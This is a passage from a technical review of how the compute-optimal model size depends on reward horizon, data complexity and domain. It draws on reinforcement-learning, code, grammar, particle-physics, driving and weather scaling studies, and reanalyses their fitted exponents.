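To isolate the effect of horizon length, Hilton and colleagues turned MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a game. At each step the agent sees a random digit and earns 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one. Feedback is immediate, so it would make sense to judge each answer by its own reward. They made the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), where h is the horizon length, and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero, so only the answer's own reward counts.

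Because the digits are independent, later rewards carry no information about the answer. They add pure noise, whose variance is a geometric series:

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …)·Var(r) = γ²/(1 − γ²)·Var(r) = ¼(h + 1/h − 2)·Var(r)

Var(r) is the variance of a single reward. The sum is zero at h = 1 and more than 63 times Var(r) at h = 256. The parameter updates also contain noise unrelated to delay, because each batch is a random sample of digits and the agent chooses its answers partly at random. The total variance is therefore a constant plus a term that is nearly proportional to h except at the shortest horizons. The number of samples needed should follow the same pattern.

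Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each network needed to reach 99% accuracy. The count was close to linear in h, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as h rose, probably because of imperfect training settings.

Doubling the horizon doubles the need for data only once the delay term outweighs the constant, and the constant turns out to be large. The fitted laws of Hilton and colleagues give these best sizes for a budget of 10^15 FLOPs:

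| Horizon length | Size exponent | Best model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.8 million |
| 16 | 0.77 | 1.3 million |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.9 million |
| 256 | 0.66 | 0.6 million |

A horizon 256 times longer made the best network only about three times smaller or, equivalently, made a network of 500,000 parameters the best choice at about four times the compute. The falling exponents seem to contradict the prediction that only the coefficient changes, but Hilton and colleagues attribute them at least partly to a measurement problem. At long horizons, the larger networks had not trained long enough to become the best choice, so the fitted exponents are probably too low.

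The experiment confirms the direction of the effect in a digit task where actions have no lasting consequences. In most games, an action changes what happens next, and a late reward may also be hard to find. The digit task has neither difficulty, so longer delays could hinder learning much more in other tasks.

### Procgen and Dota 2

The other experiments used real games. Procgen is a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, and Hilton and colleagues chose three of them, each with an easy and a hard mode. They trained convolutional networks, from 1/64 to 8 times the standard size, for 200 million interactions. They also trained recurrent networks on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a strategy game, for 14 to 83 billion interactions. The table gives the best sizes at 10^17 FLOPs according to their fitted laws, next to the law for language that they used for comparison:

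| Domain | Size exponent | Best model size |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 210,000 |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 370,000 |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 760,000 |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 430,000 |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 150,000 |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.42 | 390,000 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 160,000 |
| Language | 0.50 | 29 million |

Except on the digit task, the best networks were consistently smaller than generative models with the same compute, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Dota 2 and the digit task with a horizon of 1 have similar exponents, but a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 before it is the best choice. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the horizon is responsible, if it is understood more broadly than the discount. They speculate that the difference depends on how late the rewards come for the actions the agent is currently learning,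 and this delay may grow during training as the agent moves on to skills whose rewards come later.

The size of the gap is hard to explain with the effect measured in the digit task, where 255 extra steps of delay roughly quadrupled the compute. At the same rate per step, a factor of 2,000 would take a horizon of well over 100,000 steps. This doesn't rule out delayed reward as the explanation, because a step of delay may be much noisier in Dota 2, but the two tasks also differ in almost every other respect.

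For Procgen, compute per parameter explains most of the gap. Hilton and colleagues calculate that training took about 2,100 operations per parameter for each interaction, compared with 6 per token for a language model. Convolutions use each parameter many times, and the algorithm ran each frame through the network repeatedly. With a size exponent of 0.5, this difference alone makes the best network 19 times smaller, which would reduce the language figure to 1.5 million. The Procgen optima are only two to ten times smaller than that. This correction is somewhat too large, because repeated passes also extract more learning from each frame. The Dota 2 network used just 8 operations per parameter, so nearly all of its 180-fold gap remains, and a longer horizon could plausibly explain part of it.

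The difficulty modes had no clear effect on the exponents. At this budget, the hard mode has the larger optimal network size in CoinRun and FruitBot but the smaller one in StarPilot, so the results don't support the idea that games that are harder in the designers' sense call for smaller networks. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a game easy when a near-perfect score takes little compute, even if the last few points take much more. How score relates to compute makes no difference to the learning algorithm.

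Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the precise exponents. They took snapshots during long runs instead of giving each budget its own run and learning-rate schedule, one of the faults researchers later found in the first language measurements. The exponents changed over the course of training, the runs were noisy, and Dota 2 had only one run per network size. Replacing intrinsic performance in CoinRun with the ratio of failures to successes also raised the exponents from 0.46 and 0.43 to 0.53 and 0.48. They consider the differences in the coefficient too large to be artefacts, but leave open whether careful measurement would give an exponent of 0.5 everywhere.

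Zheng and colleagues fixed some of these faults. They set the batch size and learning rate separately for each budget, let the learning rate decay fully in every run, and repeated each run ten times. Their StarPilot exponent of 0.44 is below both earlier values, although they measured size in operations per frame. At ten times the compute used for the fit, their law overestimated the best size by 31%, but this error made almost no difference to performance.

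### Where noise is not the whole problem

The argument from noise assumes that more samples can make up for a longer horizon at any network size. This assumption may fail for value-based methods, which learn to predict future reward and use those predictions to choose actions. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that every model size has a largest useful batch, beyond which averaging over more samples makes overfitting worse. Larger models tolerate larger batches, so with these methods a noisier signal could favour a larger network.

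Long horizons can also remove the benefit of size. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) examined offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded behaviour. Larger networks helped on simple tasks but not on complex tasks with long horizons, and changing other design choices in nine sets of experiments didn't solve the problem. The paper's hypothesis is that the horizon itself is the obstacle. If so, a small network is the better choice on such tasks only because a large one performs no better, and larger networks would help if an algorithm shortened the effective horizon.

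### Expensive environments favour larger models

The calculations so far treat the environment as free. A physics simulator can take more computing than the agent's network, and Hilton and colleagues account for this by replacing the cost NE with

(N + N_e)·E

where N_e is the size of a network that would cost as much to run per interaction as the environment does. If the agent's network is a tenth of that size, doubling it raises the total cost by only 9%. The balance between the penalties becomes

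(1 + N_e/N)·α(N_c/N)^α = β(E_c/E)^β

The new factor in front makes the optimal network larger. When α and β both equal 1/3, the condition simplifies to N²/(N + N_e) = N_0, where N_0 is the optimal size if the environment uses no compute and the total budget is the same. If running the environment takes ten times as much compute as running a network of size N_0, the optimal network is 3.7 times larger than N_0. If it takes a hundred times as much, the optimal network is 10.5 times larger. When the network uses far more compute than the environment, the original law applies again. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually inefficient to use a model that takes much less compute to run than its environment, at least when training starts from scratch.

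In a domain with late rewards and a slow simulator, the late rewards reduce the optimal model size and the slow simulator increases it. The increase is easier to calculate, because a developer can measure N_e directly, whereas nobody has a reliable way to measure a real task's horizon in the broad sense.

### Delay still costs data after pretraining

All these agents started with random parameters. But language models start reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which they learn to predict trillions of tokens. Developers then reward them for correct answers to maths problems or for completing tasks with software tools.

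Late rewards remain a poor source of information at this stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the next token gives a model at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. A verdict of success or failure gives at most 1 bit, and only after more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or perhaps a million on a long task with tools. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the essay notes that partial scores could supply more and that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about a careless internet comment. Even so, the information per unit of compute falls in inverse proportion to the length of the task.

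The noise argument also partly carries over. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that one source of variance in policy gradients for language-model agents grows about linearly with the number of steps. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that the total variance also depends on how the actions are correlated and what the algorithm treats as the expected reward, so the number of steps alone does not determine how much the variance grows.

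Experiments show that longer horizons can both help and hinder training. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained a research agent that calls search tools. When the agent was allowed 75 rounds of tool use from the start, its performance on held-out tasks declined during training, and the extra rounds early on mostly prolonged failed attempts. *Long-MDR* therefore starts with a lower limit and raises it as the agent improves. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) similarly assumes that the horizon should depend on the agent's current competence. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) let a model write up to 32,000 tokens per maths problem instead of 14,000. The model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final level, because a longer horizon also gives it more room to reason.

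### Does the best pretrained model get smaller?

When training starts from scratch, the rewards have to train every parameter, but after pretraining they only have to adjust a model that already works, and the adjustment can be tiny. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. In one experiment, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplied about 320,000 bits of reward. The smallest standard LoRA for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that much information, and training it worked as well as training the full model.

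Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, reaching 91% on a test of school maths by using rewards to train only 13 parameters of a model with more than 7 billion. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions reached 83%. Larger models needed smaller adjustments to get within 5% of their best performance. The result may overstate how well the method works, since the model may have seen similar problems in pretraining, but it shows that effective model size can mean two things: the number of parameters that the rewards can make useful, which could be only a few, and the number the model benefits from, which includes the billions that pretraining had already made useful.

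At a fixed budget for reinforcement learning alone, larger models usually perform better. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on maths problems. Larger models improved faster per unit of compute and per problem, but the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. At low budgets the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one, because the same compute allowed more training steps. The old trade-off between model size and data therefore still applies, but at a much larger size. Khatri and colleagues compared a model with 8 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion per token and has many more in total. The larger model reached much higher performance and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

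Neither comparison gives a compute-optimal size, because both leave out pretraining compute. The larger models had used far more of it before the experiments began and started from a better position.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train models of four sizes on puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move of its solution was right. Shen and colleagues fitted a law to 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and used it to find the best way to divide any total compute budget between the two stages.

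As total compute grew, larger models became optimal, just as in pretraining alone. The optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. The number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the usual optimum for the compute spent on pretraining. If optimal model size grows as the square root of pretraining compute, spending 20 to 28% of the total on reinforcement learning makes the best model only 11 to 15% smaller than if all of it went to pretraining. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weakly pretrained model wasn't worthwhile, so delayed reward didn't justify shortening pretraining.

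Chess puzzles are short, and the penalty could grow on tasks with thousands of steps. If reinforcement learning took 90% of the total compute and pretraining kept its usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the best model would be about three times smaller. Khatri and colleagues cite a published example far below that share, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. But they also describe reinforcement learning compute growing more than tenfold from one generation of models to the next. Measuring the penalty on long tasks would require varying the horizon and the size of the pretrained model together while counting all the compute, and none of these studies does that.

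## Does more complex data make smaller models optimal?

Training data can also be complex in itself, because it is hard to compress, varied, noisy or low in quality. Pure unpredictability raises only E in the loss law, which does not change the optimal model size. Noise and useless examples raise B, which favours smaller models at a fixed compute budget. A larger stock of rules or facts raises A, which favours larger models, though it may raise B as well. Most measures of complexity mix these effects, so only experiments can show whether more complex data favours larger or smaller models.

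### Grammars of rising complexity

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, trained language models on artificial languages of adjustable complexity. Each language came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a category, such as "sentence", with a string of categories and words. Text is generated by applying randomly chosen rules until only words are left. The simplest grammar had 3 categories, 20 words and at most 2 options per category. The most complex had 100 categories, 2,000 words and up to 100 options per category.

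To measure complexity, Pandey ran gzip, a common file-compression program, on samples of each language and divided the compressed size by the original size. The ratio rose from 0.11 for the simplest grammar to 0.61 for the most complex. Pandey then trained models of six sizes, from about 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and fitted the loss law to each language separately. The paper describes six grammars but lists only five fits. The last two columns below follow from the fitted constants:

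| Compressed size ÷ original size | α | β | Size exponent | Best size at 10^16 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 680 million |
| 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 450 million |
| 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 150 million |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 150 million |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 22 million |

As the data gets harder to compress, returns to parameters roughly halve, but returns to data fall by a factor of nine. The data penalty shrinks so slowly that most extra compute has to go into data, and the best model at 10^16 FLOPs becomes 30 times smaller. Pandey also checked whether some other feature of the grammars was responsible. The fitted constants still changed with compressibility when the vocabulary was fixed at 300 words, and they hardly changed across different grammars whose compression ratios stayed between 0.32 and 0.40.

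This looks like strong support for the 2021 suggestion, with complexity defined as resistance to compression, although the exponent falls in two separate drops, each after a flat stretch. The second drop, from 0.40 to 0.20, is based on a single language.

The fits are also in doubt, because four of the paper's five irreducible losses are negative (−0.73, −0.26, −1.45, −1,693 and 1.17). An irreducible loss is an entropy, which cannot be negative. Taken as printed, the constants would give negative losses for every run on four of the five languages. They are probably logarithms that the paper presents as ordinary values. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the logarithms of A, B and E and converted them afterwards, and Pandey used fitting code from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which reports its constants as logarithms. The best sizes in the table assume that the constants are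 logarithms, but the size exponents don't depend on this.

Reading these values as logarithms makes them possible, but −1,693 then becomes an irreducible loss of zero, even though the grammar makes random choices that no model could predict. Getting the irreducible loss wrong also distorts the exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving it out can cut a fitted exponent by more than half.

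The smallest models seem to have barely learned anything. For the simplest language, the fitted law adds about 8.5 to the smallest model's loss because of its size, however much data it trains on. Guessing at random among 20 words would give a loss of only about 3. Pandey used the same learning rate and batch size for all the models, and if a small model learns too slowly, the fit attributes its high loss to its size. This would explain the oddest number in the table, a best size of 680 million parameters for a language of 20 words. The direction of the trend may hold with better tuning, but the exponents shouldn't be used for forecasts.

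### Structure and randomness

A grammar with more options is both more intricate and more random, so Pandey's experiment can't show which of the two favours data. Barkeshli and colleagues instead simplified real text in stages. At the simplest stage, each token depended only on the one before it, and token pairs were as frequent as in the original text. The intermediate stages used text written by very small transformers with one or two layers. Each step towards real text added structure and made the next token more predictable, with the estimated entropy falling from 5.40 for token pairs to 4.04 and 3.81 for the intermediate stages and 3.18 for real text.

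The average exponents for small transformers trained on the word pairs imply a size exponent of about 0.36. The intermediate stages give 0.46 and 0.48. Barkeshli and colleagues report 0.42 for real text in the same setup, using a different fitting method. Optimal model size therefore seems to grow faster when the data has more structure, though the exponent does not rise steadily. In another set of runs, with standard rules for setting the learning rate and initial parameters, real text gave about 0.48, so changing the training method moved the exponent as much as going from word pairs to real text.

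The two studies use "complex" in opposite ways. For Barkeshli and colleagues, real text is the most complex because more of it depends on what came before, while Pandey's most complex language is the least predictable. But in both studies, more predictable data favours larger models.

### Code and ordinary text

Computer code should be a good test of this pattern, because it has strict rules and compresses much better than prose. Pandey predicted that the optimal model for code would have more parameters and train on less data than the Chinchilla law implies for the same compute, and estimated that developers could have matched StarCoder, a code model, with 24% less compute.

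The first measurement is weak evidence that more complex data makes smaller models optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.53 for code and 0.50 for web text, but they estimated these exponents from only four compute budgets. The gap of 0.03 changes the optimal size by just 15% over a hundredfold increase in compute. They concluded that scaling does not depend on the dataset as long as the model sees each example no more than once.

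Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, found the opposite in a much larger experiment. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. Their fitted values, α = 0.485 and β = 0.298, give a size exponent of 0.38. If their law and the refitted Chinchilla law both hold outside the ranges they were fitted on, the best code model and the best text model would both have about 80 million parameters at 10^18 FLOPs, but at 5.4 × 10^21 FLOPs the best code model would be about a third the size of the best text model.

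They checked the prediction at this larger budget by training three more models:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The middle model was the best, even though it had just over a third of the parameters recommended by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The losses differ by less than 2%, as expected near the optimum, where loss changes little with model size. But the comparison doesn't depend on the form of the loss law, and it is the best evidence here that code needs more data per parameter than text.

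Luo and colleagues think the reason is repetition. A model learns the common patterns of code quickly, and after that it has to train on many tokens to learn anything new. This could explain why Pandey's prediction failed. Pandey applied gzip to one sequence at a time, so the compression ratio measures repetition within a file but not similarity between files. Both make data easier to compress, but only similarity between files makes the next file less informative.

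A third result conflicts with both of the others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on seven programming languages. For their recommended mixture of languages, they report a size exponent of 0.219 and a data exponent of 0.686 in the loss law. These imply that N_opt grows as C^0.76, close to Kaplan and colleagues' old estimate for text. Yang, Guo and colleagues measured the loss on writing code and translating it between languages, not on predicting ordinary code, so their result isn't directly comparable. Their constants also need some caution, because for one translation task they print a size exponent of 6.4, which would mean that doubling the model divides the size penalty by more than 80.

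At a fixed compute budget, languages with high returns to data relative to size, such as Python, favour larger models, because the size exponent, β/(α+β), rises as β grows relative to α. Yang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their exponents, writing that these languages favour larger training sets. Python was also the least predictable of the seven languages, as measured by irreducible loss. If its exponents are right, its optimal model size grows faster with compute than that of the more predictable languages, which is the opposite of Pandey's trend.

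### Facts need storage, skills need examples

Code and prose also differ in what a model has to learn from them. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, held the training data fixed and tested which model size was best for each skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and evaluated them on 19 datasets. The best model for factual questions was larger than the model with the best overall loss, while the best model for code was smaller.

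One possible reason is that only a fifth of the training text was code, while well over half was rich in facts. If only a share s of the data helps with a skill, the model effectively has sD tokens to learn it from, and the best size is proportional to s^a. With a = 0.5, raising the share from 11% to 80% would make the best model 2.7 times larger. When Roberts and colleagues varied the mixture at their smallest budget, the best size for code rose with the share of code. But when code and factual text had equal shares, the best size was still larger for questions about facts than for code.

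They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and take more capacity to memorize. If so, data that is hard to compress favours larger models, whereas in Pandey's experiment it favours smaller ones. These can both be true because data can be hard to compress for different reasons. The capital of a country can't be derived from grammar, but it comes up repeatedly, so a model gains from storing it. A random choice between two grammatical options is also hard to compress, but storing it is useless because the next choice is independent. The first kind of incompressibility adds to A, and the second adds to E and to the noise in the data.

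The best model size also depended on which public dataset Roberts and colleagues used to measure the loss, varying by up to nearly 50% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. Differences in test sets could explain some of the disagreement over code, since Luo and colleagues trained on public code but tested on a company's private codebase.

### Varied pretraining on particle jets

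Variety is a separate property from compressibility. Variety within a task seems to favour larger models. Roberts and colleagues found that the optimal model was larger for coding tests with less common programming languages than for tests in Python alone, although they hadn't designed the study to test this. Variety in the data a model sees before it learns the task can have a different effect.

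Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues tested this on particle jets in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026). A jet is a spray of particles that a quark or gluon produces after a high-energy collision. The task was to sort simulated jets into ten classes by what produced them, such as a top quark or a Higgs boson. Uslu and colleagues used transformers of 12 sizes, from 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters. They trained some from random parameters and pretrained the others to classify jets from one of four datasets. Every pretrained model saw about 25.6 million jets, so the pretraining sets differed only in composition.

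The narrowest set contained only ordinary jets from light quarks and gluons. The others added jets from hypothetical heavy particles that decay into two parts, into three or four parts, or into any of these. After pretraining, each model went through fine-tuning, a further round of training on the ten-class task. Five repetitions of each combination made 300 fine-tuning runs. Uslu and colleagues estimated the size exponent both with the fixed-compute method and by fitting the loss law:

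| Pretraining data | Fixed-compute method | Fitted loss law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary jets | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary jets and two-part decays | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary jets and three- or four-part decays | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| All of these | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model is 11 times larger if the exponent is 0.52, but less than three times larger if it is 0.22. This fall in the exponent is far bigger than the disagreement between the two methods, except for pretraining on ordinary jets alone. In that case, one method shows no effect and the other a moderate one, and Uslu and colleagues say the loss law fitted poorly.

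The paper's explanation is that pretrained features substitute for parameters. A model that already recognizes a jet with three prongs doesn't have to learn this from the new task, so a smaller model can reach the same loss and the optimal size can grow more slowly with compute. But the training curves show that pretraining helped the larger models most, although it helped at every size. If it simply made up for missing parameters, the small models should have gained most. Another explanation, consistent with the loss law, is that pretraining raised α, the returns to size, and so lowered the size exponent.

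Variety may not be the cause, either. The heavy-particle jets made the pretraining data more varied, but also more like the final task, in which most classes come from particles that decay into several parts. Uslu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Adding many new kinds of jet unrelated to the ten classes could help separate them.

The compute budget in this analysis also covers only fine-tuning. Including pretraining would probably raise the exponent. Every model saw the same number of jets in pretraining, so the added compute is proportional to model size. It would rule out large models at small budgets but matter much less at large budgets, so the optimal model size would rise more steeply with compute. Leaving pretraining out is reasonable for a physicist who downloads a pretrained model.

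The result therefore doesn't confirm that complex domains need smaller models. The model's earlier training became more complex, but the ten-class task stayed the same throughout, and pretraining made it easier.

### Noisy and low-quality text

Developers try to remove the third kind of complexity more often than the other two. According to Pandey's summary, the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly compared text collections in 2024 and found that the size exponent was higher when the data was cleaner and of higher quality. DeepSeek attributed this to good text being logically clear and easier to predict after enough training. The finding agrees with the trends in Pandey's grammars and in the simplified text of Barkeshli and colleagues, where the optimal model is also larger when the data is more predictable.

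In the simplest model of bad data, some tokens are useless. If half are, the best model size is about 1.4 times smaller at any budget and the best number of tokens per parameter doubles. As with noisy rewards, this changes the coefficient but not the exponent. For cleaning to raise the exponent, as DeepSeek reported, it must change how quickly the penalties shrink, not just remove useless tokens.

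*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) later found neither effect when it compared several methods of selecting text from two large web collections. The best ratio stayed at about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter with every method, within the margin of error, and showed no clear trend as compute grew. A filter that doubled the useful share of the text should have halved this ratio. Both collections had already been partly cleaned, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect for very poor data, but it suggests that ordinary filtering can improve a model without changing its best size.

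*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) attributes the unusual balance between model size and data in its chemistry models to redundancy, imbalance and gaps in the training set. *Predict before you train* (2026), which found a size exponent of 0.21 for another family of jet models, is more cautious about the cause. Weak signals, redundant examples, ambiguous labels and the inherent randomness of particle physics could all slow the returns to data, and a fitted curve can't distinguish between them. Cleaning the data can't remove quantum randomness, but removing duplicates or correcting labels may make the optimal model larger.

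Some apparent differences between datasets come from how the results were analyzed, not from the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* notes that, for the compute budget of DeepMind's Gopher, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of text and 73 billion on another. The two figures come from different methods, and the lower one relies on a faulty fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the lower figure rises to about 72 billion, almost eliminating the difference.

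## How much does the optimal model size differ between fields?

The optimal model size is nearly the same for different collections of web text, but it differs much more for other kinds of data. At equal compute, the best model for predicting traffic is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The domain may explain part of that gap, but researchers in different fields also divide their data into different units, use networks that need more or less compute per parameter, and score their models in different ways.

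### Early evidence for a common pattern

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, compared machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on increasingly large portions of each training set and searched for the best model size at each step. In all four domains the error fell as a power of the amount of data, but at very different rates. The exponent was about 0.07 for next-word prediction, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.35 for images. Doubling the data therefore lowered the loss by roughly 4% for next-word prediction and 22% for images.

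Changing the network's design made little difference to the exponent of the learning curve. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which process sequences differently, improved at the same rate with more data on word-level language modelling. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, but more data helped both equally. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs shift the learning curve down without making it steeper, and that its slope probably depends on the domain.

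The exponent also depends on how guesses are scored. With the same networks and images, it was 0.31 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its first five counted. The curves also include the irreducible loss, which makes up most of the loss for text, so the exponent for words is probably too low.

The best model size also grew with the amount of data, D, as D^0.57 for images and D^0.69 for words. These powers aren't size exponents in the sense used here, because Hestness and colleagues fixed the amount of data rather than compute. For predicting single characters, switching from one standard training algorithm to another raised the power from 0.78 to 0.92 and multiplied the parameters needed by 8 to 11, with no change in the domain.

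Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, measured the best size for a given amount of compute. They trained transformers to predict the next token of images, videos, images paired with captions, and computer-generated maths problems, and compared them with the earlier language models of Kaplan and colleagues. The size exponent was close to 0.7 for every kind of data. Their fitted laws give these optimal sizes at 10^19 FLOPs:

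| Data | Size exponent | Best model size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.73 | 270 million |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.64 | 79 million |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.75 | 61 million |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.65 | 51 million |
| Video | 0.71 | 66 million |
| Images followed by captions | 0.72 | 39 million |
| Maths problems | 0.69 | 24 million |

The optimal text model is 3 to 11 times larger than the others, though the lines look almost the same on a graph that covers many powers of ten. If complexity means the amount of detail in an image, it has little effect on optimal size. The largest images have 16 times as many pixels as the smallest, but their optimal model is only about a third smaller. Returns to model size (α) fell from 0.24 to 0.13, but the size exponent stayed at about 0.65, so returns to data must have fallen in a similar proportion.

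Maths has the smallest optimal model, although many people would call it the most complex domain in the table. But a program generated the maths problems, so they are more uniform than those in textbooks. The networks for maths, images and video were also about ten times narrower, relative to their depth, than those for text.

The exponent of 0.73 for text later proved too high, and the other lines may be too steep for similar reasons. The correction barely changes the optimal size for text at 10^19 FLOPs, where the refitted Chinchilla law gives 260 million parameters. Later measurements in other fields, especially driving, have widened the range of optimal sizes.

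### Nearly half a million hours of driving

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers at Waymo, a self-driving car company. A model receives a description of the past 5 seconds, including the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and the position and speed of everything that moves, and predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The task resembles language modelling because the model predicts motion tokens, each covering half a second of one road user's movement.

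They applied the fixed-compute method to 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets. The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.63, with an uncertainty of 0.08 in the exponent, and the best number of examples grew as C^0.44.

These exponents add up to 1.07, whereas they would add up to 1 if compute were proportional to parameters times data. This may be because compute per parameter falls as the models grow. According to the paper's formulas, attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, roughly doubles the compute needed for the smallest models but adds only about a quarter for the largest. If compute per parameter were constant, the same balance between size and data would give a size exponent of about 0.59.

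At equal compute, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that rare situations are at least partly responsible. Most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to see enough unusual manoeuvres. If complexity means that the important cases are rare, driving is complex in a way that fits the 2021 suggestion, because the model learns little from most examples, which makes B large and the best model small.

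Baniodeh and colleagues also suggest that driving needs less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning. That would lower A instead of raising B, and would make driving the simpler domain. Training on a selection with more difficult scenes could separate the two explanations. If rare situations are the cause, the model would learn more from each example, and the best model at a given budget should be larger. They suggest sampling difficult scenes more often but did not try it.

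Some of the factor of 50 comes from how the driving data was prepared. Each example covers 16 seconds, and a new one starts every 1.5 seconds, so an average second of driving appears in about five examples. If the model learned nothing from the repeats, they would make the optimal model about 2.6 times smaller. Each example also has 673 tokens that describe the scene and only 176 that the model must predict. Excluding attention, training therefore takes about 14 operations per parameter for each predicted token, compared with 6 for a language model, which makes the optimal model another 1.7 times smaller. Together the two effects explain a factor of about four, which leaves a factor of about eleven for rare situations, stored knowledge and everything else.

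Models with lower loss also drove better. In simulated drives, the models trained with more compute had fewer failures, such as collisions or progress much faster or slower than a human driver's. The models could also learn about Waymo's own cars by observing other vehicles. When Baniodeh and colleagues left Waymo's cars out of the predictions during training, ten miles of observed traffic were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrated driving.

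A small model can also partly make up for its size by producing several answers. Baniodeh and colleagues had three models of different sizes each sample between 8 and 1,024 possible futures per scene, then grouped these into six. With more samples, the predictions became more accurate and covered more of the possible manoeuvres, so a small model could compete with a larger one that used the same compute at run time. Past a certain point, further samples added little and the larger model was the better choice.

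### Weather, molecules and language

Weather falls between driving and language. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained transformers to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather with hourly snapshots since 1979 and 71 variables at each point of a global grid. As training compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.584 and the best number of snapshots as C^0.431.

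The training years contain only about 330,000 snapshots, and many runs went through them more than once, so these exponents describe learning from repeated data. Subramanian and colleagues tested the trend at compute budgets 5 and 37.5 times their largest. They trained models of about the recommended sizes, 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters, for roughly 6 and 14 passes through the data. Both models performed worse than predicted. They kept improving on the training years but stopped improving on a later year, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Stronger measures against overfitting did not restore the trend.

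*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing designs and gave different advice. It found that, at a fixed budget, more training data helps more than a larger model. Subramanian and colleagues say that these runs stopped at 10^18 FLOPs and before a full pass through the data, and that some of the designs had no clear optimum.

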